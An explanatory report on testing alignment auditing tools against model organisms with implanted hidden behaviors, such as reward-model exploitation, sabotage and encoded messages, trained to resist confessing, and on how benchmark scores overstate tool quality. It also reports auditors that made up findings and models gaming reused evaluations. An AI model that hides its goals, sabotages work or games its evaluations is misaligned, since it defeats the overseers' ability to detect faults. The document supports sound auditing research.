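# Detecting When Alignment Auditing Tools Are Tuned to Their Testbeds

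## How alignment auditing tools are tested

An alignment audit is an investigation of an AI model for hidden or unintended behavior or goals. The auditor can be a person, a team of researchers or another language model. Ordinary safety tests measure something the tester chose in advance, such as how often a model agrees with a false statement. An auditor must determine whether anything is wrong with the model without being told what to look for, using only the model and perhaps some of its training data.

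*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein et al., 2025), a paper from Claude's developer Anthropic, uses the example of a corporate spy to explain why audits are needed. The spy does good work to further a private agenda, so a manager who checks only the work won't discover the agenda. A language model could similarly pass tests of its behavior if training had given it a goal that good behavior serves.

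Developers now run audits before they release models. Anthropic's July 2025 post *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an audit that was part of the company's checks on Claude Opus 4. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists adversarial auditing as one of the company's three ways of measuring alignment, along with fixed evaluations and monitoring. Rosu and Wang (2026) write in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning* that developers increasingly leave this work to automated systems.

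An auditing tool is any technique an auditor uses on a model. Black-box tools use only the model's inputs and outputs, so anyone who can send the model text can apply them. White-box tools use the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) or its internal activity while it processes text.

### Why testers plant the answer

Nobody can say what share of a real model's faults an auditing tool finds, because there is no complete list of those faults to check against. When an auditor reports nothing wrong, the model may be sound or the auditor may have missed something. A reported fault is easier to check, since other people can try to reproduce it, but it doesn't show how many other faults the auditor missed.

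To test an auditing tool, researchers train a model to have a known unwanted or odd behavior and give it to an auditor who does not know what the behavior is. They can then check the auditor's findings against the behavior they implanted. Researchers call such a model a model organism, a term borrowed from biology, and a set of model organisms used together to score tools is a testbed suite.

In January 2026, Anthropic tested a light version of its pre-release audit. It trained three models to sabotage work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, mostly when the setting looked like internal use at Anthropic. It then asked a human auditor, working with an automated agent, to identify the saboteurs in a group that also included two harmless models. They identified all three. Anthropic had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so the result covers only the easy case.

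### The hidden-objective game

A model that conceals its fault is a harder case. Tests of auditors on such models follow the pattern of the game that Marks and colleagues ran, in which one team trained a model and four other teams audited it. A strict information barrier kept the auditors from learning what was wrong with the model or how it had been trained.

The implanted fault concerned reward models, which developers often use to train chatbots. A reward model is a second network that imitates the scores of human raters, and training reinforces the answers it scores highly. Reward models make mistakes, and a chatbot might learn to exploit them. The first team invented 52 such mistakes, including that reward models score recipes more highly when they contain chocolate, even where chocolate makes no sense. The team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on synthetic documents (mock paper abstracts, company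 memos, blog posts) that presented all 52 as established findings, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

The team left five of the errors out of training as a check. After training, the model exploited those five too, along with new errors it learned about only from a prompt. The team concluded that it had implanted a general objective, to do whatever reward models score highly, and not just 47 separate habits. Without a check like this, the game would have had no reliable answer key, because developers can reinforce particular behaviors but do not control what the model generalizes from them. The model at first admitted its objective fairly readily, so the team also trained it not to.

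Three of the auditing teams received the model's weights and a sample of its training data, in which one pretraining document in 10,000 was about the invented reward-model errors. The fourth team could only send the model text and read its replies. To win, a team had to trace one odd behavior (ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself) to these errors and name more than 90% of the 52 errors.

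| Team | Access | Route to the key documents | Hours of work, summed over researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and data | Reading the model's internal activity | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and data | Internal activity, together with prompts that made the model reveal more | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, but no sparse autoencoders | Suspicious words in the model's output, then a keyword search of the data | 10 |
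| 4 | Text in, text out | Never found them | over 70 |

Three of the four teams succeeded, but this is weaker evidence for the tools than it seems, because all three won by finding the planted documents. A real model may have no small set of documents that explains what is wrong with it. Team 1 found the documents with a sparse autoencoder, a white-box tool. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a plain-language account of the same work, adds that an ordinary search of the training data for text of similar meaning found them equally well with the same query, though the sparse autoencoder did better on other queries. Team 3 first found them partly by luck. It noticed the name "Carlos Mendoza" in one piece of training data, searched for it, and found a synthetic document about a different Carlos Mendoza, because the language models that generate such text often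 reuse the same few fictional names. This repetition is an artifact, an accidental trace of how researchers built the model organism. Marks and colleagues think it made no difference to the outcome, since the team was about to search for "reward model" anyway.

There were only four teams, and they differed in size and background, so their results can't be used to rank tools. More results are hard to collect because expert auditors are scarce and can't repeat the game once they know the answer.

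### From human auditors to investigator agents

For that reason Anthropic replaced the human teams with investigator agents, language models that carry out an audit on their own with a given set of tools. An agent can start the same game any number of times from the same state, with no memory of earlier attempts. Researchers can therefore run the agent many times with a tool and many times without it, and compare how often it finds the implanted behavior.

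On the hidden-objective game, a single agent succeeded 13% of the time. Agents tended to fix on an early hypothesis, and when the researchers ran many in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Anthropic says agents are an imperfect stand-in for people because they also fail in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. More important for this report, the researchers used the same game both to develop the agent and to test it. They took measures against overfitting but warned that the score might still be unrepresentative.

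A single game also contains a single fault. A tool could be excellent at finding that one and poor at everything else.

### AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) widened the test to 56 model organisms, all built from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an open-weight chat model from Meta. They cover 14 behaviors. Some appear in almost any conversation, such as flattering the user or growing steadily more peppy. Others appear only in certain settings. One model gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic, another leans toward Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third inserts encoded messages about AI welfare in its output when it appears to be generating training data.

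The developers implanted each behavior in two ways.

For transcript distillation, the researchers gave a different language model hidden instructions to act out the behavior, recorded its conversations, and trained the target model on the recordings without the instructions. They made 6,000 transcripts for each behavior, half from scenarios designed to bring the behavior out or probe its limits and half from ordinary chat.

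In synthetic document fine-tuning, the target model learns a behavior from descriptions of it. For each behavior, the researchers generated 40,000 documents about PRISM-4, a fictional AI model with that behavior, and trained the target on them. At test time they tell the target that it is PRISM-4, and it acts much as the documents describe. This method is similar to the first stage of the hidden-objective game.

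Many of the resulting models gave themselves away. In their March 2026 summary Sheshadri and colleagues put the rate of confession, meaning output in which the model states its implanted behavior under questioning, at about 51% for the models trained on documents and 9% for those trained on transcripts. So a second round of training followed, in which an automated interrogator tried to extract confessions and the researchers trained the models against giving them. This too came in two versions, which rest on different training methods:

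- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows a model example prompts with the desired answers and adjusts its weights to make those answers more probable. Here the desired answers were confessions that another model had rewritten to remove the admission.
- Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) uses answers with a label of good or bad, and makes the good ones more probable and the bad ones less so. Here confessions were the bad answers and evasive replies the good ones.

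Direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of KTO, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and shifts the model's probabilities toward the better one. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) used DPO to rebuild the model from the hidden-objective game on Llama 3.3 70B, pairing answers that exploited many reward-model errors with answers that exploited few.

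AuditBench contains 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviors, two ways of implanting them and two kinds of training against confession. A model organism's construction recipe is the combination of data, training method, base model and training against confession that produced it, so each behavior comes in four recipes.

These tests depend on the models actually having the behaviors implanted in them, and the evidence for that is a little mixed. The developers scored all 56 Llama models on scenarios meant to elicit the implanted behavior, and every one showed it more strongly than the untouched base model. They also released versions built on Qwen3-14B, a smaller model. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested 13 of these against stricter criteria fixed in advance. The behavior had to appear in more than half of the responses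 to prompts that should trigger it, and the lower end of the confidence interval for the increase over plain Qwen3-14B had to be at least 20 percentage points. Seven of the 13 passed. That result does not carry over to the Llama models, on which the main results rest, but when an implanted behavior is weak, an audit may fail because of the test model rather than the tool.

### The tools

The default agent in AuditBench can only converse with its target. It writes the user's messages, can add instructions at the start, and reads the replies. The experiments then add one tool at a time. Most of the tool names below recur in the literature.

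- Prefilling: the auditor writes the first words of the model's own answer, for instance the opening of a private note about a secret goal, and the model continues from there.
- User persona sampling: the auditor makes the model write the user's side of the conversation. Training against confession mostly concerns the assistant's side, and the invented users sometimes bring up subjects connected with the implanted behavior.
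- Text completion: the auditor drops the chat format altogether and gives the model a scrap of raw text to continue, which can be as short as "Dear".
- Sparse autoencoders (SAEs): a separate network breaks the model's internal activity down into a large number of "features", many of which correspond to a recognizable topic. The auditor reads which features are active and looks for topics that do not belong.
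- Logit lens: this takes the model's internal state partway through its layers and converts it directly into predictions of the next word, as if the computation had stopped there.
- Activation steering: the auditor adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity while it writes, to push its output in some direction. One such pattern is the difference in activity between an honest and a dishonest answer.
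- Activation oracles: a second language model takes the first one's internal activity as input and answers questions about it in ordinary English.

The suite also includes Petri, Anthropic's open-source program for automated red-teaming, whose summaries the agent can read. Three of the black-box tools (prefilling, user persona sampling and text completion) also come in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs, runs them all on the target and returns the results. The agent can give the helper model a hint to follow when writing the inputs. In total, the suite has 12 tools, or 13 configurations with the default agent.

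The model that praises Anthropic researchers behaves normally with everyone else, so an agent that only chats with it rarely sees anything odd. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave the agent scaffolded user persona sampling, the target wrote messages from invented users who introduced themselves as Anthropic staff. The agent sent those messages back as its own, saw the target suddenly become enthusiastic, compared this with the target's responses to other users, and correctly identified the behavior.

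### How the score works

Each configuration gets 16 runs on each of the 56 models, 896 in all. During a run, the agent keeps a log and a file for each behavior it suspects, and at the end it narrows these behaviors to a list of at most ten. A language model judge then compares the list with the true description of the implanted behavior. The run succeeds if any guess captures the core of that behavior, and the judge has instructions to reject vague guesses. The tool's score is the share of runs that succeed.

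Two features of this set-up make it easier than a real audit. The agent's instructions state that researchers have implanted a behavior, so it never has to decide whether the model has one. The agent also gets ten guesses, with no penalty for wrong ones as long as one is right. Rosu and Wang, who trained auditors by reinforcement learning, found that they had to include targets with no implanted behavior to keep false alarms down. AuditBench measures how often a tool helps to find an implanted behavior, but not how often the tool would raise a false alarm on a model without one.

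Researchers can also test a tool without an agent, which takes fewer resources. They run the tool on a fixed set of prompts and have a classifier judge whether the output points toward the implanted behavior. Tools that do well on this test often fail to help an agent, and AuditBench calls this mismatch the tool-to-agent gap. Some agents barely use the tool, while others follow false leads from it or draw the wrong conclusion from the right evidence. The score with an agent is therefore a better guide to how useful a tool is, though it also reflects the agent's own ability.

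By that measure, the default agent succeeds in 35.5% of runs, rising to 58.0% with the best tool, which is a scaffolded black-box tool. (In the March summary, which predates the current results, the default agent's rate was about 37%.) These are averages over models that vary widely in difficulty, partly depending on their recipe.

Other groups now measure new tools against the same models. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, for example, tests two methods on them. Both compare a fine-tuned model with a reference model, one through changes in the weights and the other through differences in their next-word predictions. Sharing a suite makes results comparable, but it also gives researchers a score to beat, 58.0%.

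There are signs that a tool's success on one test model may not carry over to another. In the original hidden-objective game, user persona sampling revealed information about the reward-model errors in 1.2% of samples, and a prompt that described the assistant in the third person did so in 11.4%. Sheshadri and colleagues found that both rates fell to nearly zero on the rebuilt model, which had learned from the same synthetic documents, after it was trained not to confess. An auditor's score can also be misleading. Two of the simpler rewards that Rosu and Wang tried produced auditors that made up alarming findings or stated conclusions they had not established.

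Suppose a new tool scores 65% on AuditBench. The tool might help auditors find more faults in models where nobody planted them. Or its developers, after many rounds of adjustment against the benchmark's 56 models, might have fitted it to the way other researchers happened to build those models. The score would be 65% in either case, so a higher score alone doesn't show that a tool improves auditing.

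## What it means for a tool to be tuned to a testbed

Separating the two explanations for that 65% takes three numbers. Hold the tool, the investigator agent, the number of guesses and the judge fixed, and let

- S be the tool's measured score on the testbed suite,
- R be its expected score on new behaviors implanted with the same construction recipes,
- P be its expected score on the models an auditor wants to audit, supposing someone knew their true faults and could mark the answers.

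Only S appears in a results table. The amount by which it misstates the tool's real worth is S − P, and bringing in R splits that error into two parts:

S − P = (S − R) + (R − P)

The term S − R concerns the particular models in the suite, and part of it is chance. AuditBench's 896 runs per tool cover only 14 behaviors, so a tool that happens to suit three of them has an advantage on about a fifth of the score. The rest is mostly adaptive overfitting, the inflation that arises when developers use earlier scores on a test to make later choices. Sheshadri and colleagues adjusted their tools on 12 of the 56 models. For example, they tried nine strengths of activation steering and kept the one that best balanced useful output against garbled text. Their published averages include those 12 models. Choosing among nine settings probably inflates a score very little, but hundreds of such choices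 might inflate it noticeably (the next section gives bounds). *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) explains that a score generalizes only if the test data are independent of whatever is being tested, which is no longer true once developers have used the data to shape it.

The term R − P is distribution shift, a difference in kind between the suite's models and the real cases. It includes artifacts. In the first version of AuditBench, a data error caused models trained with KTO to continue past the end of their answer and write the user's next message. The developers found this in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, corrected the data and retrained the models. Before the correction, every new model trained with that recipe would have done the same.

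### Why fresh models reveal only part of the error

Suppose the developers of a suite train a second batch of models with new behaviors but the old recipes. A tool's score on this batch estimates R, so any drop from the original score estimates S − R. Training more such models makes the estimate of R more precise, but the gap between R and P stays the same because each new model has the same artifacts as the old ones. Learning about R − P requires changing the recipe or finding models with faults that nobody planted.

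Suppose a tool samples raw text from the target model and flags recurring topics. Half the models in the suite learned their behavior from synthetic documents and tend to reproduce fragments of them, so the tool does very well on those models. But the models that auditors care about acquired their faults in ordinary training. No documents describing those faults exist, so these models have no such fragments to reproduce.

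| Models | Agent with the tool | Agent alone | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The suite (S) | 70% | 42% | 28 points |
| Fresh models, same recipes (R) | 68% | 42% | 26 points |
| Models under real audit (P) | 40% | 39% | 1 point |

S − R is 2 points and R − P is 28. The developers could truthfully report that their result held up on models the tool had never been run on, yet the tool would still be nearly worthless in a real audit. A second tool could have the same S and P but an R of 42%. Its total error would also be 30 points, but almost all of it would come from the particular models in the suite, and testing on the fresh batch would reveal it immediately. A held-out set would therefore fix the second tool's score but not the document-spilling tool's.

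Some benchmark developers already run both kinds of check. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) does so for CORE-Bench, which tests whether AI agents can reproduce published results. A revised version adds 10 tasks made by the original process, and a separate set has 19 tasks from fields other than the original three (computer science, medicine and social science).

Without such checks, even a very large gain is hard to interpret. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an agent with a new honesty-steering tool found the implanted behavior in about 83–91% of runs on AuditBench, against 35–39% with the benchmark's own honesty steering and 42–44% with no steering. The paper attributes the gain to a better steering method and a better set of examples for finding the honesty direction, which may well be right. But the test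 used only AuditBench's document-trained models. AuditBench's scaffolded text completion also scores high on those models (86.6% after SFT against confession, 82.6% after KTO), yet its advantage largely disappears on models trained on transcripts and then with KTO, where no tool in AuditBench beats the default agent by more than 2.1 points. The new steering tool may do better on those models, but results from document-trained models can't show whether it does.

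### Leaked answers and lenient judges

A score can also mislead without any overfitting. One cause is answer leakage, where the investigator agent or its designers already know which behaviors are in the suite. Samuel Marks explains in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* that audits are especially exposed to this because nearly all the work goes into forming the right hypothesis. For example, once an auditor suspects that a model sabotages its successor's training, checking is fairly easy. A researcher who knows that the test includes such a model may therefore unintentionally nudge the agent toward that hypothesis.

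The agent might also have learned the answers in training, if its data is recent enough to include AuditBench's paper, which lists all 14 behaviors in a table. If the agent used its ten guesses on ten different behaviors from that list, without messaging the target, it would be right for 10 of the 14, or 71% of the time, which is better than any of the benchmark's real tools.

Milder hints about the testbed also count as tuning. In AuditBench's three scaffolded tools, which top its ranking, the instructions to the helper model mention that the implanted behavior is not harmful or toxic but relates to general worries about AI safety. An auditor of a real model wouldn't have this information. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), which tests a way of amplifying a model's hidden preferences, the auditors know that they are looking for a preference but not whether it is for owls or for Fanta. They get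 the same hint before and after the amplification, so the comparison is fair, but the detection rates are probably higher than an auditor without the hint would reach.

If particular behaviors leak, S rises but R does not, because R concerns new behaviors. The result resembles adaptive overfitting, but it can appear the first time anyone runs the tool. Testing the tool on new models with the old behaviors would not reveal it. If only the type of behavior leaks, R rises too, and the error appears in R − P instead.

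The other way is a lenient judge that gives credit for answers that don't identify the behavior. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) shows what such a judge might accept. In one of its experiments, an auditor without a list of candidate behaviors examined AuditBench models and a clean model with no implanted behavior. When the models were instructed not to deny having a goal, the auditor rarely concluded that the clean model had none. Its main mistake was to report a vague, benign-sounding goal that would fit almost any model. A judge that accepted such answers would raise S, R and P together, so S − P could be zero even though all three were too high.

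| Cause of a misleading score | How it arises | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive overfitting | Scores on the suite guided the tool's design | S − R |
| Distribution shift | The suite's models differ in kind from real cases | R − P |
| Answer leakage | The agent or its designers know what to look for | S − R if particular behaviors leak, R − P if only their type does |
| Lenient judge | Vague or wrong answers earn credit | In neither difference, because S, R and P all rise |

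A later section describes a test for each cause.

### Hard cases

On this account, a tool is tuned to a testbed to the extent that its score depends on features of the testbed that real cases lack. Some tools are hard to classify.

P has to specify what access the auditor has, because that determines whether a tool that compares a fine-tuned model with its base model could be used in a real audit. Using such a tool on a testbed can look like cheating, since the comparison isolates whatever the researchers changed, but a developer auditing its own model may well have earlier versions and be able to make the same comparison. An outsider who holds only the final weights can't, and Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Model Organism Lottery* that many frontier models have no natural reference model. Even for the developer, some distribution shift probably remains,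 because the implanted behavior is most of what changed in a model organism, whereas ordinary post-training changes many things at once. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) warns for a similar reason that narrowly trained models may be an unrealistic proxy for broader training.

A tool that specializes in one kind of behavior raises a different issue, because its average score depends on the mix of behaviors in the suite. With Petri's summaries, AuditBench's agent found the model that defers to users in 41 of 64 runs, against 17 for the default agent. For the model that cares strongly about animal welfare, it succeeded in 37 runs, against 60 for the default agent. On a suite split equally between these two behaviors, the agents would nearly tie, with 78 and 77 successes in 128 runs. A larger share of deference would favor the agent with Petri's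 summaries, and a larger share of animal welfare would favor the default agent. This is only a problem if someone presents the specialist as a general tool. If a claim covers only deference, P should be limited to deference too, and by that standard Petri's summaries clearly help.

R − P can also be negative, in which case the suite understates a good tool's performance. Francis Rhys Ward, in *Three types of model organism*, classes AuditBench's models as worst-case organisms, which researchers build to be harder to audit than real misaligned models. If they are harder, S is a lower bound on P, and a high score is very good news. A commenter objected that this is only a hope, and Ward replied that the method requires good reason to believe the test case is strictly harder. For AuditBench, the evidence is mixed. Training against confession makes the models harder to audit (across all tools,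 agents succeed in only 22.2% of runs on the hardest recipe), but Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that narrow training may make them easier to audit than models whose faults emerged more diffusely.

A suite can even be hard by accident. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) re-examined 19 small model organisms and found that the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of the base model's general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The study doesn't establish that losing this knowledge made the logit lens work worse. But if clumsy training hides a behavior from one tool and exposes it to another, suites can't be ranked on a single scale of difficulty, and none can count as the worst case.

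Finally, tuning a tool on a suite can produce improvements that transfer. Suppose months of adjustment raise S from 40% to 60% and P from 38% to 50%. The gap has grown from 2 points to 10, so the score overstates the tool's ability more than before, but the tool has also become much better at real audits. Developers build auditing tools by adjusting them against test models, and Sheshadri and colleagues needed several rounds of adjustment before agents could use the output of their sparse autoencoders at all. A large S − P is therefore a reason to discount a score, but it doesn't show that the tuning was wasted.

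### Which models does a suite stand for?

All of these verdicts depend on P, and nobody knows the population behind it. There is no list of misaligned models to sample from, and the ones that matter most may not exist yet. Biologists have a similar problem with mice and fruit flies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Organisms* (2026) says philosophers ask how such organisms represent other systems and what justifies choosing them. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* describes model organisms in AI as deliberate samples from the class of all models with some property, such as a secret loyalty. The sample is far from random, and the dispute is over whether variety can make up for that.

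The argument for testing on varied models is that a tool that succeeds on models with different data, training methods and base models is probably detecting something they share, most likely the behavior itself. No single model organism has to resemble the real case. Ward makes a similar point about behavior: if several independent ways of constructing a model all produce the same tendency, we can be more confident that a real system would show it. Sheshadri and colleagues also recommend testing on many kinds of model, because nobody knows which recipe best matches the difficulty of auditing future frontier models.

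But nearly all the models were also made in the same way. A researcher chose a behavior, generated data about it and trained the model on that data in a short, concentrated burst. Alex Cloud and Stewy Slocum argue in *Narrow finetuning is different* that such training leaves the rest of the model's behavior unconstrained, makes the planted topic too prominent in the model's internal representations, and produces learning that breaks easily when the context changes. Slocum ran into the second problem when trying to build auditing testbeds out of implanted false facts. The models brought up the facts in barely related conversations, which made the audits too easy. *on model organisms 1* compares the AuditBench models to mice bred to develop a disease, whose illness may look like the human one without being the same.

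A suite can also be less varied than it looks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) studied harmful test prompts, not model organisms, and found that prompts in public benchmarks resemble each other more than three times as closely as they resemble ordinary user traffic. It concludes that a clean result on a benchmark is not evidence about deployment without a further assumption linking the two.

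The best evidence on the dispute comes from *The Model Organism Lottery*, which gives some support to each side. Szablewski and colleagues used seven training methods to implant three harmless behaviors, such as a preference for Italian food, and adjusted the training so that the models in each family showed the behavior about equally often. How easily white-box tools could read a behavior still varied widely with the method, and the ranking of methods often changed from one behavior or base model to another, which is a strong argument against relying on any single method. But the most realistic method, which mixed the behavior into the base model's original preference training, nearly always scored lowest or second lowest for activation oracles and steering. If real faults resemble the behaviors implanted this way, an average over many methods will overstate P, and the score on the least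 favorable method is the better guide. The models had only about a billion parameters, so this may not hold for larger ones.

Current model organisms could still be quite a good match for some deployed or future models. Cloud and Slocum note that some deployed models do undergo narrow training, for instance when customers fine-tune them, and that a future scheming model's tendencies might also be prominent and fragile.

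No single number can currently measure "general auditing skill." The term can describe success across a stated range of behaviors, training recipes and base models, together with the assumption that real cases resemble some of them in the respects the tool depends on. Stating that assumption lets critics challenge it. Marks suggests a more direct approach of having agents audit commercial models whose faults were discovered after release, such as the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy. Those faults are real, but they include only the ones people noticed, and an investigator agent's training data may already describe them.

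## Why repeated scoring on the same models misleads

The gap between a tool's score on a suite and its expected score on new models made with the same recipes, S − R, is partly luck. If researchers choose their tools before they see any scores, a textbook formula limits how large this luck can be. But people who build auditing tools usually use the scores to revise them. The theory of that practice, adaptive data analysis, is little more than a decade old.

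### Tools chosen in advance

Suppose a suite contains n model organisms, each an independent draw from the population of possible ones. On each model a tool gets a result between 0 and 1, the share of its runs that succeed, and S is the average of the n results. Hoeffding's inequality, which the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963, limits how often this average strays from R by more than a margin ε:

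Pr( |S − R| > ε ) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²)

The right-hand side shrinks quickly as n grows. But ε enters as a square, so halving the margin takes four times as many models.

Now let there be k tools. The chance that at least one of several mishaps occurs is never more than the sum of their separate chances, a rule known as the union bound. So the chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most k times as large:

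Pr( some score is off by more than ε ) ≤ 2k exp(−2nε²)

To find a margin that holds for all k tools with probability 1 − δ, set the right-hand side equal to δ and solve for ε:

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

With δ = 0.05, the formula gives these margins, in percentage points:

| Tools tested (k) | n = 10,000 | n = 56 | n = 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 18 | 36 |
| 50 | 2 | 26 | 52 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 31 | 62 |

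A test set in mainstream machine learning may well have 10,000 cases. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviors, and models that share a behavior are not independent cases, so its effective n is somewhere between 14 and 56 (a later section shows how to count it). Running a tool 16 times on each model measures its performance on those models more precisely but doesn't raise the effective n.

These margins are worst-case guarantees, and typical errors are smaller. Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most erratic results possible, where a tool succeeds completely on half the models and fails completely on the rest. The union bound adds the k tools' chances of error as if no two tools ever erred together. Even if a tool's results vary widely, with a standard deviation of 0.4 per model, the typical error of its score is about 5 points on 56 independent models and 11 points on 14. A margin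 of 26 points means only that the formula can't rule out an error that large.

The number of tools, k, has little effect on the margin because it appears inside a logarithm. On 56 models, going from one tool to 1,000 widens the margin from 18 points to 31. For a fixed number of tools, cutting the suite from 56 models to 14 doubles the margin.

### The luck of the winner

Researchers usually report the tool with the best score, and that tool tends to have benefited from luck.

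Suppose 12 tools, the number of tools in AuditBench, are equally good and would each succeed on 40% of new models. The suite has 14 independent cases, and results have a standard deviation of 0.4 per case, so each tool's score has a standard error of 0.4/√14, or about 10.7 percentage points. If the errors are independent and roughly normal, the highest of the 12 scores will be on average 1.63 standard errors, or about 17 points, above the true rate. The top-scoring tool will therefore appear, on average, to succeed about 57% of the time, even though it is no better than the other 11.

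In practice the tools' errors are correlated, because the same investigator agent runs every tool and a blatant behavior is easy to find with any of them. Shared luck raises or lowers all 12 scores together, so it doesn't help any one tool win. If the errors of any two tools have a correlation of ρ, the winner's expected excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which reduces it to about 12 points when ρ is 0.5 and 8 points when ρ is 0.8.

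AuditBench's best tool leads the default agent by 22.5 points. The winner's luck would account for perhaps a third of that lead if errors overlap heavily, but it could account for most of it with 14 cases and fully independent errors. Overlap seems far more likely, so most of the lead is probably real, but the published averages alone aren't enough to confirm this.

A second score for the winner, on models that played no part in the choice, removes this kind of inflation.

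### When scores shape the next tool

Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, study AI systems that repeatedly modify themselves and keep whatever scores best. They name three ways such a system can accept a change that doesn't help. Picking the best of several candidates favors lucky ones, and testing over many rounds makes it more likely that a useless change will score well by chance. Both problems would exist even if every round used fresh test cases, and standard corrections such as the union bound handle them. The third, adaptive dependence, comes from reusing test cases, and the standard corrections don't cover it.

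Hoeffding's inequality assumes that the tool was chosen independently of the models in the suite. Suppose a developer adds a phrase to a tool's prompt and the score rises by two points because one model in the suite happens to react to that phrase. The developer keeps the phrase and tries another edit. After 30 such edits, the prompt contains a lot of information about these models, and the tool's score on them no longer estimates its score on others.

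The union bound still applies, but it has to cover many more tools. Suppose a developer tests 50 versions in turn and learns only whether each one beat a fixed target. The result for the first version determines which of two second versions the developer writes. There are four possible third versions, eight possible fourth versions, and about 2⁵⁰ possible versions in all. The developer tests only 50 of them, but the results on the suite's models determine which 50, so the guarantee must hold for every version the developer might have reached. Replacing k with 2⁵⁰ raises the margin from 2 points to 4 for 10,000 cases, and from 26 to 59 for 56 cases. A developer who sees exact scores has far more than two possible next steps after each test.

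In general, k yes-or-no answers lead to about 2ᵏ possible tools. The logarithm of 2ᵏ grows in proportion to k, so the margin grows like √(k/n) instead of √(ln(k)/n). Each extra test therefore widens the margin much more than it would if the tools had been fixed in advance.

*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015), the paper that founded the field, examines how many cases an analyst needs to answer m questions about a population, each to within a fixed tolerance. If the analyst fixes the questions in advance, a number of cases proportional to log m is enough. If each question may depend on earlier answers and the analyst sees exact averages, the number grows in proportion to m, which is no better than following the textbook advice to collect a fresh sample for every question. A single round of adaptation can make this larger sample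 necessary, as when the analyst asks many fixed questions and then one more that combines the answers.

### The boosting attack

The growth like √(k/n) might seem to come from crude counting. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that an error of this size really can occur, by means of an attack on a machine-learning contest. The organizers hold n secret yes-or-no labels, and contestants submit lists of guesses and see what share of each list is correct. A contestant who knows nothing about the subject proceeds as follows:

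1. Submit k lists of random guesses.
2. Look at the score of each list.
3. Keep the lists that scored 50% or better and discard the others.
4. For each item, give the answer that most of the remaining lists give, and submit the result.

With 4,000 labels, a random list typically scores within a point of 50%. The lists that survive step 3 are correct on about 50.6% of the items on average. About 200 of 400 submitted lists survive, and a majority vote among them is right on about 57% of the labels. The final list still has no predictive value, and it would score about 50% on any other set of labels.

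Blum and Hardt prove that after k submissions scored on n labels, the bias is at least of order √(k/n) with probability two thirds, so four times as many submissions roughly double it. They simulated the attack with 12,000 random labels, of which 4,000 determined the public score. When contestants saw every score to five decimal places, as is usual, the final list's public score was strongly biased. The list did about as well as coin-flipping on the other 8,000 labels. The attacker didn't need to know which labels counted toward the public score. Rounding the scores wouldn't have helped much, since the proof still holds if the rounding errors stay below 1/√n, about 1.6 percentage points here.

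Suppose auditing tools A and B disagree on 28 of a suite's 56 models, and each finds the implanted behavior in 14 of those 28. A developer writes rules that choose between A and B by some incidental feature of the target, such as the length of its first reply. None of these rules helps predict which tool will succeed on a new model. If the developer tries 28 of them, keeps those with above-average scores and combines them by majority vote, the combined rule will choose the successful tool on about 20 of the 28 disputed models. Its score on the suite will be about 11 percentage points higher than that of either tool alone, but it will do no better on new models.

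Repeated scoring on the same models can mislead even when the developer has no intent to cheat or is an automated system. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) studies automated search, in which a language model writes programs and revises them based on their scores, and reports that leading models exploit a reused evaluation without being prompted to. This doesn't establish how often the problem arises in ordinary development. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, which the next section examines, found little sign of it in more than a hundred contests.

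### The reusable holdout

The two best-known remedies limit how much each answer reveals about the test cases.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, propose an algorithm called Thresholdout. It requires a development set, which the analyst may study freely, and a held-out set that only the algorithm can read. Before the analysis begins, someone chooses a threshold T (say 4 points), a noise level and a budget B. For each tool or hypothesis that the analyst submits, the algorithm then does the following:

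1. If the budget has run out, refuse to answer.
2. Compute the average score on the development set and on the held-out set.
3. Compare the gap between them with T, after adding random noise to the threshold.
4. If the gap is smaller, return the development-set score.
5. If the gap is larger, return the held-out score plus random noise, reduce the budget by one and draw new noise for the threshold.

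In step 4 the analyst learns only that the two scores roughly agree. In step 5 the analyst learns that the tool has overfitted the development set and gets a noisy estimate of its true performance. The noise makes the algorithm differentially private, which means that replacing any single held-out case would hardly change the probability of any answer. Computer scientists invented this property to protect individuals in databases, but it helps here because a tool built from such answers can't depend much on any particular held-out case, so its score on those cases will be close to its score on new ones. Thresholdout can answer a number of questions exponential in n, provided that fewer than about n² of them overfit.

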